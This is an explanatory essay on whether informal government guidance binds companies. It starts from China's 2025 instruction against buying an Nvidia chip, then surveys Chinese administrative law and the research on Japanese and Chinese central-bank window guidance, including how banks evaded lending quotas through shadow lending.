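# How binding is informal state guidance over AI compute and large model development

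## What informal guidance is and how to tell whether it binds

In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, told Alibaba and other companies to stop testing an Nvidia chip and cancel their orders for it. No published rule required this. The people who described the instruction in Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) asked for anonymity because the decision was not public.

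Informal guidance is any state request or instruction to companies that is not itself compulsory under a statute or formal regulation. It can take the form of a phone call, a meeting, a letter, a published opinion or a voluntary standard. Window guidance, meaning unpublished instructions that officials give directly to selected companies, began as a way for central banks to steer lending. Lawyers in Japan and China use the term administrative guidance for official advice or requests that create no legal duty. Companies often follow informal guidance anyway. When and why they comply matters for AI because a government that wants to slow, direct or inspect the training of large models can issue guidance long before it has a law.

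Chips are a natural target because they supply compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute providers own data centres full of these chips and rent out the computing power, so a developer can train a model without owning any chips. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second performs about 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days of constant work, and 10,000 such chips perform about 8.6 × 10^25. Limiting a company's chips therefore roughly limits how large a model it can train in a given time. Compute-based safety controls, which work through chips, data centres or the size of training runs, rely on this relationship.

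### From statutes to phone calls

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) ranks the state's instruments in a strict order. Only the Congress (China's legislature) and its Standing Committee can pass laws, and they alone can legislate on crimes, on the expropriation of private property and on the basic customs, financial and foreign-trade systems. The State Council, China's cabinet, makes administrative regulations, which the Premier signs. Ministries, the central bank and certain other central agencies make departmental rules. All of these must appear in official gazettes.

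| Instrument | Who issues it | Legal force | What a court does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binds everyone and overrides everything below | Decides cases by it |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binds everyone, within the laws | Decides cases by it |
| Departmental rule | Ministries, the central bank, other central agencies | Binds, but needs higher authority to add duties | May refer to it |
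| Normative document | Agencies at every level of government | Binds generally, but may not create permits or penalties | Can disregard it in a suit over an act based on it |
| Recommended standard | Standards authorities | None, unless a rule or contract adopts it | Considers it where a rule or contract adopts it |
| Regulatory interview | Any regulator | None in itself, though some statutes provide for it | Declines the case if the interview counts as administrative guidance |
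| Window guidance | The central bank, ministries, other regulators | None | Declines the case if the instruction counts as administrative guidance |

The most important limit here is Article 91 of the Legislation Law, which bars a ministry from using a departmental rule to reduce companies' rights or add to their duties without grounds in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. So a ministry cannot forbid a purchase on its own authority even through a formal, published rule, and a phone call has less legal standing than a rule.

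Normative documents, the notices and opinions that agencies publish in large numbers, rank just below the rules. The General Office of the State Council's *国务院办公厅关于加强行政规范性文件制定和监督管理工作的通知* (2018), a notice on how agencies should make and supervise such documents, defines them as public documents that affect the rights and duties of citizens and companies, bind generally and apply repeatedly over some period. It forbids agencies to use them to create a permit, a penalty or a coercive measure, to add conditions to an existing permit, or to add unlawfully to anyone's duties. The General Office, which is the State Council's secretariat, spelled out these limits because, it said, agencies were still issuing documents carelessly, some of them "bizarre", and infringing people's rights.

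An agency's one solid use for a normative document is therefore to explain how it will exercise a power it already has. China's market regulator did this in February 2021 with its antitrust guidelines for internet platforms. The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Strengthened regulation of platform economy in China* (2021) describes 24 articles, based on the 2008 Anti-Monopoly Law, on how officials would define a market and recognise abuse of a dominant position in it. In the same period the regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about £2 billion. Other platforms could use the guidelines to see what conduct might get them fined, so they had good reason to read them closely, whatever the document's rank.

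Recommended standards are technical specifications that a company may adopt or ignore. They become binding when a rule, licence condition or purchasing contract refers to them.

A regulatory interview (*yuetan*) is a meeting to which a regulator summons a company to demand changes. The Guangzhou Administration for Industry and Commerce, the city's market regulator, classed interviews as administrative guidance in its provisional rules, *广州市工商行政管理机关行政指导工作暂行规则*. The rules list interviews with suggestions, reminders and admonitions as "non-compulsory" methods of leading a company to act, or refrain from acting, voluntarily. Where no law or rule covers a matter, officials may choose the method and content of guidance themselves. The rules also require officials to be open and set a special procedure for guidance that could affect a whole industry. They govern only one agency in one city, but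 they show that Chinese administrators describe the practice among themselves as one that a company is always free to decline.

Window guidance, in which officials privately instruct a few companies, does not meet the General Office's definition of a normative document, which requires publication. Under the Ministry of Natural Resources' *自然资源规范性文件管理规定* (2018), a departmental rule, documents that the ministry's officials issue outside the prescribed procedure do not count as normative documents, and officials may not rely on them in managing private parties. On paper, then, an unpublished instruction from a land official gives that official no authority over a company.

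### What a company can challenge in court

Under the National People's Congress' *The Administrative Litigation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), a company can sue over particular acts, such as a fine, a revoked licence or a refused permit, but not over regulations, rules or generally binding orders as such. Article 1 of the Supreme People's Court's interpretation of that law, *最高人民法院关于适用《中华人民共和国行政诉讼法》的解释* (2018), lists ten kinds of act that fall outside administrative litigation. They include administrative guidance, acts with no external legal effect, and acts with no actual effect on anyone's rights and duties.

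The exclusion makes sense if guidance is voluntary, since a judge has nothing to undo when a company is free to refuse. It works badly when refusing has serious consequences, because officials can protect an instruction from review by calling it advice, even if a company that ignored it would be denied its next permit.

A company could argue that the "advice" was really an order. Article 12 of the Administrative Litigation Law allows suits over interference with business autonomy and over illegal demands that a company perform some obligation. Under Article 63 of the interpretation, a court must accept a suit even if the agency never drew up or served a document, provided that the plaintiff can prove that the act took place and sues in time. But it is hard to prove what an official said in a meeting, and the company normally has only six months to file. The disputed act usually stays in force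 during the case, and the company will still have to deal with the agency afterward.

Article 53 of the same law allows courts to scrutinize published guidance a little more. A company that sues over an administrative act may ask the court to review the normative document on which the agency based it (this is ChinaFile's translation; others use "regulatory document"), but it cannot sue over the document alone. The article covers only documents issued by State Council departments and local governments, so the State Council's own documents are exempt. Departmental rules are also exempt.

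Article 148 of the Supreme People's Court's interpretation lists the grounds for finding a document unlawful, which include exceeding the agency's powers, conflicting with a higher law, adding duties without a legal basis, and seriously breaching procedure by skipping approval or publication. A judge who finds such a fault disregards the document in that case and sends a recommendation to the agency that wrote it, but no court can strike the document down. The court may also recommend that the agency amend or repeal the document, and the agency must then reply in writing within 60 days. *Top court to review legality of govt documents when hearing lawsuits* (Cao, 2018) reported that in October 2018 the Supreme People's Court published details of nine cases in which people had asked for such a review, its first release of the kind. These cases show that courts use the power, but nine selected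 cases don't show how often or how boldly they use it.

Window guidance also escapes review under Article 53, since there is no published document to review and often no formal act to sue over. A company can sue if an agency openly punishes it for refusing, because a penalty is a formal act. The agency would then carry the burden of proof and have to produce the documents it relied on, but it could hardly produce an instruction it had never published. Officials would therefore probably back unpublished guidance with measures that don't require them to mention it, such as delaying a permit, opening an investigation under another law or giving a grant to a competitor.

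### Four questions to ask of any guidance

Legal force is a poor guide to whether companies will comply. Guidance is binding in practice when a company acts against its own preference because refusing would hurt it more than complying. The evidence is a company that keeps acting against a known preference. Four questions help predict whether guidance will bind, and they apply equally to a letter from the US government and a phone call from Chinese officials.

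Whether informal guidance binds depends partly on who receives it. Officials can telephone five large companies and follow up with each, which they cannot do with five thousand. They can also pick the companies with the most to lose. But everyone else remains free to do what those companies may not, and if the market has many small buyers, they can buy much of what the five large ones give up.

Whether informal guidance binds depends partly on the lever behind it, meaning what the state can withhold or impose if a company ignores the guidance, such as a permit, credit, funding, an import clearance or an investigation. The size of the lever matters, and so does how often the company is exposed to it. A company that must renew a licence every year depends more on official goodwill than one with a permanent licence. Levers suit guidance best when officials can use them quietly, without issuing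 a decision that the company could contest.

Officials can check compliance with some kinds of guidance more easily than others. A central bank that sets a lending quota can check the returns that banks already file, and customs officials can count chips that enter a country lawfully. What a company computes on those chips once they are running in its data centre is much harder to see from outside.

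A company can evade guidance by following its wording while reaching the discouraged result another way. An instruction not to buy a chip, for example, leaves open whether the company may rent one. Narrow wording makes evasion easy, and guidance given by phone tends to have either narrow wording or no fixed wording.

The answers can be combined in a simple model. Suppose compliance costs a company *C*, and officials' use of the lever would cost it *L*. Officials would notice open refusal with probability *p* and evasion, which costs *E* to arrange, with a lower probability *q*. The expected cost is then *pL* for refusal and *E* + *qL* for evasion, and the company complies when *C* is smaller than both. If officials can rarely detect evasion, *q* is close to zero and the size of the lever hardly matters. The company evades whenever *E* is less than *C*, even if the state could close it down.

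All of these quantities change over time. As officials move on to other priorities, *p* falls, and *E* shrinks once a company has had a year to look for alternatives, so the definition includes persistence. Compliance in the first week may only be caution while a company works out how serious the officials are.

### Why binding is hard to observe

If *C* is zero or negative, guidance has no effect even though the company appears to obey it, because the company wanted to do what officials asked. A firm that has already decided to switch suppliers will let a ministry take the credit, and may use the instruction as an excuse to the supplier it is dropping. To show that guidance was binding, one has to know what the company would have done without it.

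The evidence on that point is better for the cancelled chip orders than for most cases. Several companies had indicated that they would buy tens of thousands of the chips, according to a Financial Times report cited in a Bloomberg story that The Japan Times (2025) carried. They had also begun testing the chips with Nvidia's server suppliers. However, the companies' indications are weaker evidence than signed contracts would be, and the number came from unnamed people.

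The scope of the instruction was uncertain even on the day the news broke. Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) is a corrected version of an earlier story, reissued after the Financial Times removed the word "all" from its description of the banned chips. The Financial Times had relied on three unnamed people familiar with the matter. Ghosh's Reuters report included "all" and added that Reuters could not immediately verify the claim. The word matters greatly for estimating the effect on China's compute, because it separates a ban on one workstation chip from a ban on everything Nvidia makes for AI. Several outlets carried the news, but this adds little confirmation, since most of what they printed comes from two sets of unnamed people, those who spoke to the Financial Times and those who spoke to Bloomberg, and the two sets may overlap.

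Counting official documents cannot show how China steers companies overall. Du (2025), in *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, coded AI policy documents published between 2017 and 2024 in the European Union, the United States and China, and found that binding legislation was the most common regulatory approach in the Chinese documents, with 37.9% of mentions. That may be right about what China publishes, but the count leaves out instructions like the one on Nvidia's chip, however many orders companies cancel because of them.

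News reports have their own bias, because reporters hear about an instruction when somebody who knows of it decides to talk, which is more likely when the instruction is large, costly or resented. They probably under-report guidance that companies follow without complaint, since those companies have no reason to publicize it, and guidance that companies evade, since those companies have reason to hide it.

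The best way to tell whether guidance binds is to compare companies that received an instruction with similar ones that did not, and the same company's behaviour before and after the instruction. The clearest evidence often comes when officials relax the guidance. If companies rush to resume what they had stopped doing, the guidance had been holding them back, but if nothing changes, they had probably lost interest or found another route.

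## How central banks steer lending without a legal rule

From 1961 to 1991, the Bank of Japan steered lending through window guidance, in which officials gave each large bank a lending quota. Rhodes and Yoshino (1999) point out in *Window Guidance by the Bank of Japan* that the banks had no legal obligation to comply. The trade press printed the quotas, and the banks' own figures showed how much they then lent, so researchers can compare the instruction with the result. This is rarely possible when officials give guidance on chips by phone. China's central bank, the People's Bank of China, adopted the method in 1998, but it keeps its quotas secret, so the evidence on China is weaker.

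### The quota procedure

The Bank of Japan guided bank lending in quarterly cycles. *Japanese Corporate Investment and Bank of Japan Guidance of Commercial Bank Lending* (Hoshi, Scharfstein and Singleton, 1993) reports that banks told the central bank how much they had lent and borrowed, and officials used these figures to limit each bank's loans or the increase in them. The next set of figures showed which banks had exceeded their limits.

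Lending varies with the seasons, so economists usually compare a quota with the bank's own lending a year earlier. Rhodes and Yoshino (2007), in *Japan's Monetary Policy Transition, 1955-2005*, use a measure that can be written as

*G* = (*Q* − *A*) / *A*,

where *Q* is the increase in loans that the central bank allows this quarter and *A* is the actual increase in the same quarter of the previous year. If a bank added 100 billion yen of loans last autumn and may add 70 billion this autumn, *G* is −30%. The bank's total lending still grows, but more slowly.

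The main recipients of the guidance were 13 "city banks", large commercial banks with nationwide branches and big corporate customers. Officials also set quotas for regional, trust, long-term credit and mutual banks, and after 1973 for foreign banks and small local lenders. *From Window Guidance to Interbank Rates* (Angrick and Yoshino, 2018), which compiles the figures from a bankers' magazine and a business newspaper, shows that only the city banks received quotas without a break. Sometimes the guidance also covered what the money was for. During the tightening of 1973, officials restrained loans to trading companies and advised banks on how much to invest in securities.

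The Bank of Japan did not always use window guidance to restrict lending. From July 1977 it essentially accepted the lending plans that banks submitted, but kept the procedure in place in case it was needed later. It imposed strict limits again in 1979, accepted the banks' plans in full between 1982 and 1989, and then tightened once more. In the last quarter of 1990 it cut city banks' new lending by more than 30% from a year earlier. In June 1991 it announced that it would end window guidance.

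Until 1998, China's central bank used a credit plan to directly fix how much state-owned banks lent. *To Guide or Not to Guide?* (Chen, Funke and colleagues, 2020) traces window guidance to the end of that plan. Under window guidance, officials now meet commercial banks at least once a month and tell them their lending quotas. They focus on the four largest state-owned banks, but also guide banks with mixed shareholders and smaller local banks. They often name sectors in their guidance, for example asking banks to lend less for property and more to small companies.

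| | Bank of Japan, 1973–1991 | People's Bank of China, from 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Quarterly limit on each bank's new loans, occasionally limits by type of borrower | Lending quotas, often with sectors to favour or avoid |
| Main recipients | 13 city banks | Four large state-owned banks |
| Public record | Trade press printed the quotas | Quotas secret; general remarks in the central bank's reports |
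| Main levers | Cheap central bank credit, future quotas | Penalty deposits, targeted transactions, senior appointments |

### Why banks went along

City banks were short of funds and borrowed from the Bank of Japan and from other banks to cover the gap. The Bank of Japan's discount rate, the rate it charged on loans to banks, stayed below the interbank rate throughout 1973–1991. Each loan was therefore in effect a subsidy, and the central bank decided how much each bank received. A hypothetical bank with 500 billion yen of these loans at two percentage points below the market rate would save 10 billion yen a year. Officials could reduce that saving without issuing a decision that the bank might contest.

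Rhodes and Yoshino trace another motive for compliance to how officials regulated banking before the 1970s. The authorities fixed the gap between the interest rates banks paid and charged, so banks raised their profits mainly by growing. To grow, they needed central bank loans and new branches, which the Ministry of Finance had to approve. Bigger banks also received bigger quotas. A bank that ignored its quota risked smaller quotas in future and worse terms from the central bank, so extra lending in one quarter could reduce its growth for several quarters.

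In the model above, the chance of detection *p* was close to one, because the central bank saw the loan figures, and the cost *L* recurred every quarter. Regional banks usually had surplus funds, which they lent to the city banks, so they needed little from the central bank, and their lending strayed further from the quotas. This fits the view that cheap credit made the city banks obey, but officials also tolerated larger deviations by regional banks, so the comparison does not show how regional banks would have behaved under equally strict guidance.

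In China, the central bank has punished disobedient banks through its ordinary market operations. It can require a bank to place a penalty deposit with it, which ties up money the bank could have lent, or single the bank out for a sale of central bank bills or a currency swap. *Quantities and Prices in China's Monetary Policy Transmission* (Yoshino and Angrick, 2016), an earlier paper by the two economists who compiled the Japanese quotas, also describes pressure on bank presidents personally. The governor of the central bank outranks them in the political hierarchy, and the central bank can influence who gets senior posts in their banks. A president who resists guidance may therefore harm their own career as well as the bank's finances. These studies report nothing similar for Japan's city banks.

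### How closely banks kept to their quotas

Before 1970, Japanese city banks' loans stayed within 1% of the central bank's target in every quarter for which Rhodes and Yoshino have data, except the last quarter of 1964. In their 1999 test, which covers the whole period and uses the actual quotas for city banks, they found high compliance in the first two decades and weaker compliance in the final years.

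These figures overstate the power of guidance for the years when the Bank of Japan simply approved what banks had planned. The strict periods are better evidence. Hoshi and colleagues plotted the gap between each quota and the lending that followed. In 1979 and early 1980 the gap was zero or negative, meaning that banks used their whole quota or slightly exceeded it. Those banks probably wanted to lend more than they were allowed to. The gap was also zero from 1985 to 1988, but in those years the quotas matched the banks' own plans.

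An older study by the economist Hugh Patrick, covering the 1957–58 tightening, also supports this. Patrick compared how far city banks' lending exceeded the central bank's forecast with how far people had expected it to. The actual excess averaged 83% of the expected excess during the tightening, compared with 153% in the year before. So banks held back, but they still lent more than the forecast.

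The published totals also became less reliable. By late 1990, each of the biggest city banks was taking about 1 trillion yen of loans off its books at the end of every quarter, according to a newspaper report that Hoshi and colleagues cite.

### The argument that guidance changed nothing

Even perfect compliance by the city banks would not show that guidance worked, because the Bank of Japan wanted to restrain lending across the economy, and a company that a city bank turned away could try another lender. Horiuchi (1977), in *Effectiveness of "Lending Window Operations" as a Restrictive Monetary Policy Measure*, acknowledged that most people thought guidance highly effective but argued that, on its own, it had no effect on total lending.

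Horiuchi's reasoning ran through the call market, where Japanese banks lent each other money for short periods:

1. The central bank tells city banks to lend less.
2. City banks now need less money, so they borrow less from regional banks in the call market.
3. The call rate, the price of that money, falls.
4. Regional banks earn less in the call market, so they lend more to companies instead.
5. The process continues until regional banks have replaced all the lending that the city banks gave up.

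Critics attacked the last step. A textbook model of bank reserves shows what they disagreed about. Suppose that banks must hold a fraction *r* of their deposits as reserves at the central bank. They hold *R* in total, of which *E* is more than the rule requires. Leaving cash aside, total deposits are then

*D* = (*R* − *E*) / *r*,

and total loans rise and fall with deposits. In Horiuchi's account, limits on city banks change neither *R* nor *E*, so they change who lends but not how much.

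Hidekazu Eguchi replied that *E*, the reserves banks leave idle, would rise, because banks give up less interest on idle reserves when the call rate falls. Juro Teranishi, and separately Soichi Shinohara and Atsuo Fukuda, argued that *R*, total reserves, would fall, because the Bank of Japan lent less to banks when the call rate was low. Either change could be small and still reduce deposits by much more. With a reserve requirement of 2% and reserves of 2 trillion yen, none of them idle, deposits come to 100 trillion yen. If banks then leave 20 billion yen idle, deposits fall by 1 trillion yen.

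Early tests of this gave conflicting results. Horiuchi analysed loan growth at private financial institutions from 1963 to 1975, controlling for the call rate, companies' demand for funds and their internal cash. Loan growth was not significantly lower in the three periods of tight guidance, which Horiuchi took as evidence that guidance was ineffective. Akira Furukawa then found, using monthly data for 1966–1978, that idle reserves did respond to the call rate, as Eguchi's argument requires. Horiuchi replied that this result disappeared when a few months around a large change in reserve requirements were excluded.

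Horiuchi's regression finds no significant effect of guidance, but it covers only three episodes, and guidance could still have had a sizeable effect. The regression marks each period as either tight or not tight, so it treats mild and severe squeezes alike. Rhodes and Yoshino also show that the Bank of Japan tended to tighten guidance and raise the call rate together, so a regression that controls for the call rate may attribute part of guidance's effect to the call rate.

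In their 1999 paper, Rhodes and Yoshino used the actual quotas to test whether other lenders replaced the lending of the guided banks. They rejected this idea, most firmly for the early years, when officials regulated financial markets heavily and companies had the fewest alternatives to bank loans.

### What happened to the borrowers

Hoshi and colleagues disputed both sides' assumption that one loan is as good as another. A bank that has dealt with a company for years knows things about its business that a new lender doesn't. If that bank has to cut back its lending, the company may have to pay more to borrow elsewhere, or may find no other lender.

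During the squeeze of 1979–80, some lending shifted from banks to insurance companies, which received no quotas. Insurers' loans grew fastest while bank lending slowed. But the growth of total lending also fell, so insurers did not fully offset the slowdown.

To see whether this affected the wider economy, they estimated a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts each of several time series from the recent past of all of them, on data from 1971 to 1989. They used the share of corporate loans from banks under guidance as an indicator of how tight guidance was. When this share rose unexpectedly, companies' stock of buildings and equipment grew faster for about five quarters. The share helped predict investment even with the call rate in the model, which suggests that guidance had some effect beyond that of interest rates.

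Their data cover 126 listed manufacturers. Of these, 103 belonged to a *keiretsu*, a group of companies tied by shareholdings and trade around a large bank, and 23 were independent. From 1978 to 1983, a 100-yen fall in an independent company's cash flow went with a 37-yen fall in its investment. During the tight period, the fall in investment was 76 yen. For the group companies, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero in both periods. Guidance addressed to banks may therefore have worked mainly by reducing credit to companies without close ties to a bank.

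Hoshi and colleagues caution that the share of loans from guided banks does not measure guidance alone, because a rise in the discount rate also hits the city banks hardest. Between April 1979 and April 1980 the Bank of Japan raised that rate by 5.5 percentage points, so companies faced higher interest rates and tighter quotas at the same time. The difference between group and independent companies was also larger in the financial year that ended in March 1979, only three months of which fell under strict guidance, than in the following year. They say this casts some doubt on whether monetary policy explains the difference. The sample is also small, with only 23 independent companies.

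### A strong effect that fades

Angrick and Yoshino compared Japan and China using structural vector autoregressions. These models include assumptions about which series can affect others within the same month, so that researchers can trace what follows an unexpected change in one of them. For Japan they assumed, for example, that the central bank did not adjust its quotas in the same month as its discount rate, since it set the quotas quarterly and often independently. The model also included banks' lending and deposit rates, reserve requirements, the interbank rate and the growth of bank financing, meaning all commercial bank claims on the private sector.

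Angrick and Yoshino's study is a fair test of part of Horiuchi's argument. Their model uses the city banks' quotas but measures financing by all commercial banks, so the quotas should have no visible effect if regional banks made up the difference. They found that higher quotas went with more bank financing. The relationship was strong until September 1985, where they split the data, and smaller and less certain afterward. Their measure excludes loans from insurance companies, so the result does not rule out displacement to insurers.

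They attribute the decline to companies finding other sources of money as Japan freed its financial markets. Fukumoto, Higashi and colleagues (2010), writing at the Bank of Japan, agree in *Effectiveness of Window Guidance and Financial Environment* and add that the low discount rate of the late 1980s weakened guidance further. But for much of the later period the central bank accepted the banks' own plans, and a quota that copies a bank's plan cannot restrain the bank. Some of the measured decline may therefore be due to officials no longer pressing the banks.

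Angrick and Yoshino had no quota data for China, so they scored the central bank's published texts from 2000 to 2017. They read the Chinese reports and scored each month from −2 (strong discouragement of lending) to +2 (strong encouragement). They also used a computer program to count positive and negative words in the English reports, based on a dictionary made for financial writing. For each method, they built a narrow score from passages on window guidance alone and a broad one that also included passages on credit and the economy.

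All four scores moved with bank financing before November 2008, when the global financial crisis reached China, and all four did so less reliably afterwards. The relationship weakened mildly for the narrow scores, much as it did in Japan, but mostly turned negative for the broad word-count score, as if encouragement had reduced lending. The wrong sign suggests that the broad score was no longer measuring guidance.

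Angrick and Yoshino call the scores proxies, less precise than the Japanese quotas, and say their method cannot show how precisely guidance controls lending or whether it changes who receives loans. Their 2016 paper raises the more basic problem that a central bank's words may differ from its deeds. To answer the concern that such scoring is subjective, they noted that their earlier score had a correlation of 0.9 with two scores by other economists. Those two scores measured monetary policy in general, so the close match supports Angrick and Yoshino's reading of the texts but also means that their score can hardly separate guidance from everything else the central bank was doing.

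### Surprises in Chinese guidance

Chen and colleagues tried to deal with that problem by building a five-point index of guidance for 1998 to mid-2016, mostly from the central bank's quarterly reports. The index shows strong encouragement in 1998–2000, after the Asian financial crisis, and mostly strong discouragement in 2003–2008, then changes direction several times.

The index alone cannot show that guidance affects lending, because officials also react to the economy and discourage lending when it is growing fast. Rhodes and Yoshino found the same pattern in Japan, where the central bank cut quotas after bank lending had grown quickly. To account for this, Chen and colleagues estimated a rule that predicts each quarter's guidance from the previous quarter's guidance, expected inflation and the expected gap between output and its trend. They treated any change in guidance that the rule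 did not predict as a shock, meaning a change that the state of the economy does not explain.

Chen and colleagues found that shocks to central bank guidance help to forecast bank loans, but loans do not help to forecast the shocks. Loans in turn had a significant influence on inflation and output. This is better evidence than a simple correlation, but the rule used to identify the shocks leaves out interest rates and reserve requirements, which the central bank usually moved in the same direction as its guidance. If officials surprised banks with a rate cut and friendlier guidance in the same quarter, the shock would include some of the rate cut's effect. Chen and colleagues call separating guidance from other policies a significant empirical challenge and say the results should be interpreted with caution.

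In late 2008 China's central bank removed all its rigid limits on lending and urged banks to lend. Credit surged, and by the second quarter of 2009 officials were strongly discouraging lending again. The surge doesn't clearly show that the limits had been binding, because the government launched a stimulus plan of 4 trillion yuan at the same time, which would have raised demand for loans anyway. The cause of the later slowdown is also unclear. Fukumoto and colleagues credit stronger guidance with slowing loan growth after mid-2009, and Chen and colleagues' index shows that officials pressed hard in that period, but the stimulus was also winding down.

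Chen and colleagues also compared the loans of the four big state-owned banks with those of other banks. Both groups moved in the direction of the guidance, and the state-owned banks were by and large more compliant. Chen and colleagues call this a general impression, based on comparing two series of loans without a formal test. State ownership gives the guidance more force, since the state has a say in who runs the bank. It may also make the bank less inclined to resist, because a bank that exists partly to carry out state policy loses less by complying. Either would produce stronger compliance, so the loan figures do not show whether banks complied out of fear or agreement. Lending to state-owned companies also responded more than lending to private ones, which Chen and colleagues think may worsen the allocation of credit.

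### Steering what banks lend for

Officials who want to direct an industry care about where money goes as well as how much there is. Dikau and Volz (2021), in *Out of the window?*, traced the sectors that Chinese officials asked banks to favour or avoid. They read the central bank's quarterly reports from the start of 2001 to the third quarter of 2020 and the banking regulator's annual reports for 2006–2016. They checked their interpretation in anonymous interviews with 13 people, six of them current or former officials of the two agencies.

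Both agencies used guidance for environmental ends. In 2006 the regulator began asking banks to lend less to industries that polluted heavily or used a lot of energy, and in 2007 it began asking them to favour green lending. The central bank's guidance did both from the first quarter of 2007. By the end of 2014 both agencies had stopped discouraging loans to polluters. Around the end of 2018 the central bank also dropped green lending from its priority sectors, though it continued to name others.

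Dikau and Volz state that they cannot measure whether any of this guidance changed lending. They note that air pollution fell while officials were discouraging loans to polluters, and that investment in renewable energy fell after green lending left the list, but they draw no causal conclusion. China was also reforming its energy sector, tightening its environmental law and changing its subsidies, including a phase-out of support for most solar projects that began in June 2018. Their evidence is also limited to what officials chose to publicize about the guidance, which may omit or exaggerate what they told banks.

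There is much less evidence that guidance changes which sectors banks lend to than that it changes how much they lend. Sector targets are probably also harder to enforce than targets for total lending. A central bank can read total lending from one line of a bank's accounts, but to check a target for green loans it has to rely on how the bank classifies each loan.

The reports do show how easily officials can withdraw guidance, since the central bank could drop a target just by leaving it out of its next report. Dikau and Volz point out that the agencies stopped discouraging loans to polluters in 2014, when growth in output per person fell below 7% for the first time since 1999. They also link the end of green guidance to formal guidelines on green finance that seven agencies issued in 2016.

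## How lending guidance was evaded and then turned into rules

Lending guidance lost force in both Japan and China partly because companies and banks found ways around it. A company could borrow from someone else if its bank turned it away, and a bank could keep financing a customer in a form that the quota did not count.

Until the mid-1980s, Angrick and Yoshino point out, the authorities effectively prohibited Japanese companies from issuing bonds at home or abroad, so the companies had few alternatives to bank loans. Once large companies could sell bonds, a bank's refusal to lend mattered less to them. The measured effect of guidance began to shrink at about the same time.

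In China the alternatives grew faster, and banks built many of them. Trust companies, which pool investors' money and lend or invest it, managed 2.01 trillion yuan in 2009 and 24.41 trillion by September 2017, according to *The Macro Prudential Assessment Framework of China* (Zheng, 2018). Officials were trying to limit loans to property developers, local governments and industries with surplus capacity, but banks kept money flowing to such borrowers through trust companies and securities firms. Economists call this shadow banking, meaning credit that serves the same purpose as a bank loan but escapes some of the rules.

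### How one entrusted loan gets past a quota

In an entrusted loan, one company lends to another and a bank acts as the agent. Suppose a bank has used up its lending quota when company B, a property developer, asks to borrow 100 million yuan. Company A has 100 million yuan on deposit at the bank.

1. Company A instructs the bank to pass its money to company B on agreed terms. The bank collects the repayments for a fee. Company A bears the loss if company B defaults, so the bank records no loan.
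2. Company A sells its claim on company B to a trust company, which repackages the claim as an investment product.
3. The bank buys the product for 100 million yuan, and the money goes back to company A through the trust company.
4. The bank records the product among its investments. Company B's repayments now reach the bank through the trust company.

| Million yuan | A's deposit | B's deposit | Bank's loans | Bank's investments |
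|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the entrusted loan | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| After the bank buys the claim | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| If the bank had simply lent to B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The last two rows differ only in the column where the bank records its 100 million yuan. In both, the bank has financed the developer, created 100 million yuan of new deposits and taken on the default risk, but a loan quota applies only to the bottom row.

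In the model from the first section, the cost of evasion, *E*, is the trust company's fees, and the cost of compliance, *C*, is the profit the bank would lose by turning company B away. The chance of detection, *q*, is low because the central bank is looking at the loan column. When officials tighten the quota, banks have to refuse better customers, so *C* rises while *E* stays about the same. Tighter limits should therefore produce more evasion.

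Not every entrusted loan goes through all four steps. Company A may want to lend its spare cash and keep the risk. In that case the borrower has found another lender, and the bank has not evaded the guidance.

### Shadow lending grew when policy tightened

In *The Nexus of Monetary Policy and Shadow Banking in China*, Chen, Ren and Zha (2018) tested whether tight money had this effect. They are a different team from the one that built the index of Chinese guidance. They collected records of individual entrusted loans and the balance sheets of 16 listed commercial banks. The loan records show which bank acted as agent, and the balance sheets show how much shadow credit banks then took back as investments.

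Like the builders of that index, they estimated a policy rule and treated departures from it as shocks. Their rule predicts the growth of M2, which is cash plus most bank deposits, from inflation and economic growth. It has two versions, one for when economic growth is above the government's target and one for when it is below. *How Does the Interaction between China's Monetary and Regulatory Policies Impact Shadow Banking and Total Bank Credit?*, a VoxChina summary of this research, reports that the rule tracks actual M2 growth very closely.

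Between 2009 and 2015, tighter policy reduced ordinary bank loans, as the central bank intended, but it also made shadow loans rise rapidly. This rise offset the expected fall in ordinary loans, so policy had much less effect on total bank credit. Most of the shadow lending was at non-state banks, meaning all commercial banks except the largest, which the central government controls. This fits the earlier impression that the big state-owned banks complied more closely with guidance.

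Chen, Ren and Zha studied tight money together with formal lending limits. Until 2015 the law capped a bank's loans at 75% of its deposits, and regulators also restricted loans to risky industries. When money is tight, deposits grow slowly and banks run into the 75% limit, which gives them a reason to record credit as something other than loans, even without a quota from officials. The study's results therefore apply to window guidance only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, because relabeling a loan to meet the legal limit also helps a bank meet an informal quota. But a bank may be able to bargain over a quota, which it can't do with a statute, so the pressure to relabel was probably weaker under guidance alone.

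Banks bought other assets partly to evade lending limits and partly because of what Zheng calls an "asset drought", a shortage of profitable loans as the economy slowed. Their interest margin fell from 2.7 percentage points in 2014 to 2.2 in 2015. By the end of 2015, bonds, shares and other investments made up nearly 25% of the banking sector's assets. Banks would have bought some of these assets even without limits on lending.

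### From quotas to scores

The central bank had already begun to formalise its control of lending with a 2011 mechanism that tied each bank's credit growth to its capital and the needs of the economy. Officials still managed a quota for each bank, and Zheng notes that the system gave them strong power to adjust quotas and use window guidance. Banks generally used up their whole quota every year, whatever the quality of the loans, to secure at least as large a quota the next year. This makes exactly filled quotas harder to interpret, because the banks may want to lend more, as seems likely in Japan in 1979, or may just be protecting next year's quota.

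According to the People's Bank of China's *China Monetary Policy Report Q4 2015*, banks' assets had become so varied that officials found it increasingly difficult to achieve their aims by targeting "narrow loans" alone. From January 2016, they replaced the mechanism with the Macro-Prudential Assessment, which scores banks every quarter. They described the change as a move from guidance beforehand to monitoring during the process and evaluation afterwards.

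The assessment scores banks out of 100 in each of seven categories: capital and leverage, assets and liabilities, liquidity, interest-rate pricing, asset quality, cross-border financing, and the execution of credit policy. The overall score is the average. A bank with 90 or more gets an A, a bank with at least 60 but less than 90 gets a B, and the rest get a C. A bank that fails any indicator in the capital or pricing categories also gets a C, whatever its average.

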